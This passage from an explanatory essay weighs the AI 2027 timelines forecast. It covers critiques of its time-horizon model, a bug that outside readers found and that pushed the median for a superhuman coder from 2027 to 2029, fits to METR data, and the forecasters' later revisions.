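The definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require it to choose good experiments, but Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first one would have at least as much research judgement as the median researcher at a leading company. If it has less, it will choose worse experiments, and computing power will limit how many it can run, however quickly it codes them. titotal raises the more general possibility that time horizons miss something fundamental about what makes a good AI researcher, so a system could score extremely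 well and still be unable to do the job.

Researchers could test this by giving an AI and a team of people the same open problem and equal computing budgets, and letting each choose its own experiments. Engineers or AI coders of equal skill would carry out the experiments. Kokotajlo's view would gain a lot of support if the AI's choices led to improvements at least as large as the team's on problems whose answers weren't already published.

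LeCun's complaint about self-driving cars applies to robots in general. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told *The Guardian* that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require far more practical skills for coping with real-world complexity, and that people were starting to appreciate how much the world's inertia would slow things down. The early milestones that Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast don't require robots, because they expect AI to automate coding and AI research first and then to use the gains on everything else.

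A robot that learned an unfamiliar physical job in about 20 hours, as the teenagers in his example learn to drive, would directly resolve his complaint. If AI companies automate their research and robots still improve no faster than before, the order of events Kokotajlo expects is wrong. Neither result would affect a forecast of AGI defined by cognitive work alone.

### Checks that found something

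Lifland and Jurkovic used ranges for most inputs, but the program fixed acceleration at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes. titotal thought treating the 10% as certain was a serious mistake. In an update dated May 2025, Lifland replaced the 10% with a range, and his median moved by only about a month. Putting a range on an input mostly affects how wide the forecast is. Together, all the changes in that update moved the upper end of the horizon model's 80% range from 2039 to 2052.

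The same update also works as a sensitivity analysis, because Lifland reported how much each change moved the horizon model's median by itself. The largest was a better treatment of diminishing returns, where each further improvement takes more research, which added 13 months. Letting acceleration begin later in some runs added 5 months. The separate effects add up to 21 months but the actual change was 18, partly because each figure comes from random runs and is accurate only to within a month or two. titotal did a similar test on the original gaps model and found that removing AI's contribution to its own research delayed Lifland's median by four years. These tests show which assumptions affect the forecast most, but not whether those assumptions are correct.

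titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that help from AI had made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced the difference to a bug. Lifland had meant the speed-up to grow gradually from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, reaching 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the program made it 3.06 times there.

Fixing the bug moved the horizon model's median nine months later. Combined with the earlier changes, many of which another reader, Peter Johnson, had suggested, the fix moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't run the model on past data before publishing, and said that doing so would have caught the bug. It paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

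A rough version of this check needs only a calculator. METR put GPT-3's horizon at 80% reliability at about 2 seconds, which is 8.8 doublings short of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. Those doublings would have taken 40 months at a steady 4.5 months each, or 69 months if each was 10% shorter than the one before and the next would take 4.5 months. GPT-3 came out about 56 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so neither curve fits well. The AI Futures Project doubts that a 2-second horizon for GPT-3 is meaningful.

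A good fit to past data is only weak evidence that a forecast is right. titotal fitted two curves with three inputs each to METR's 11 data points and could hardly tell them apart, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, none of which he endorsed, and gave the dates when each would reach Jurkovic's requirement and Lifland's.

| Curve | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of ten years |
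|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating case, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady, at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady, at METR's pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

The curves have dates, so later events can contradict them. Mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder, so either the two fastest curves were wrong or a horizon of a month and a half isn't enough for one. METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months looks too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability. At METR's pace, that would have grown to about four hours by spring 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by then.

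The dated predictions in *AI 2027* have been useful in the same way. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from their earlier estimates of 65% and 75%. They were grading their own work, and a single percentage doesn't show the large differences between predictions. The scenario put a superhuman coder 23 months after publication. If the pace stays between 70% and 90%, that milestone would come after 26 to 33 months, between mid-2027 and early 2028.

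Their forecasts have moved in both directions as evidence came in. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. By the end of 2025, his date for the similar automated coder was more than a year later, and he wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues reversed most of that delay. They moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, and by November they expected even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.
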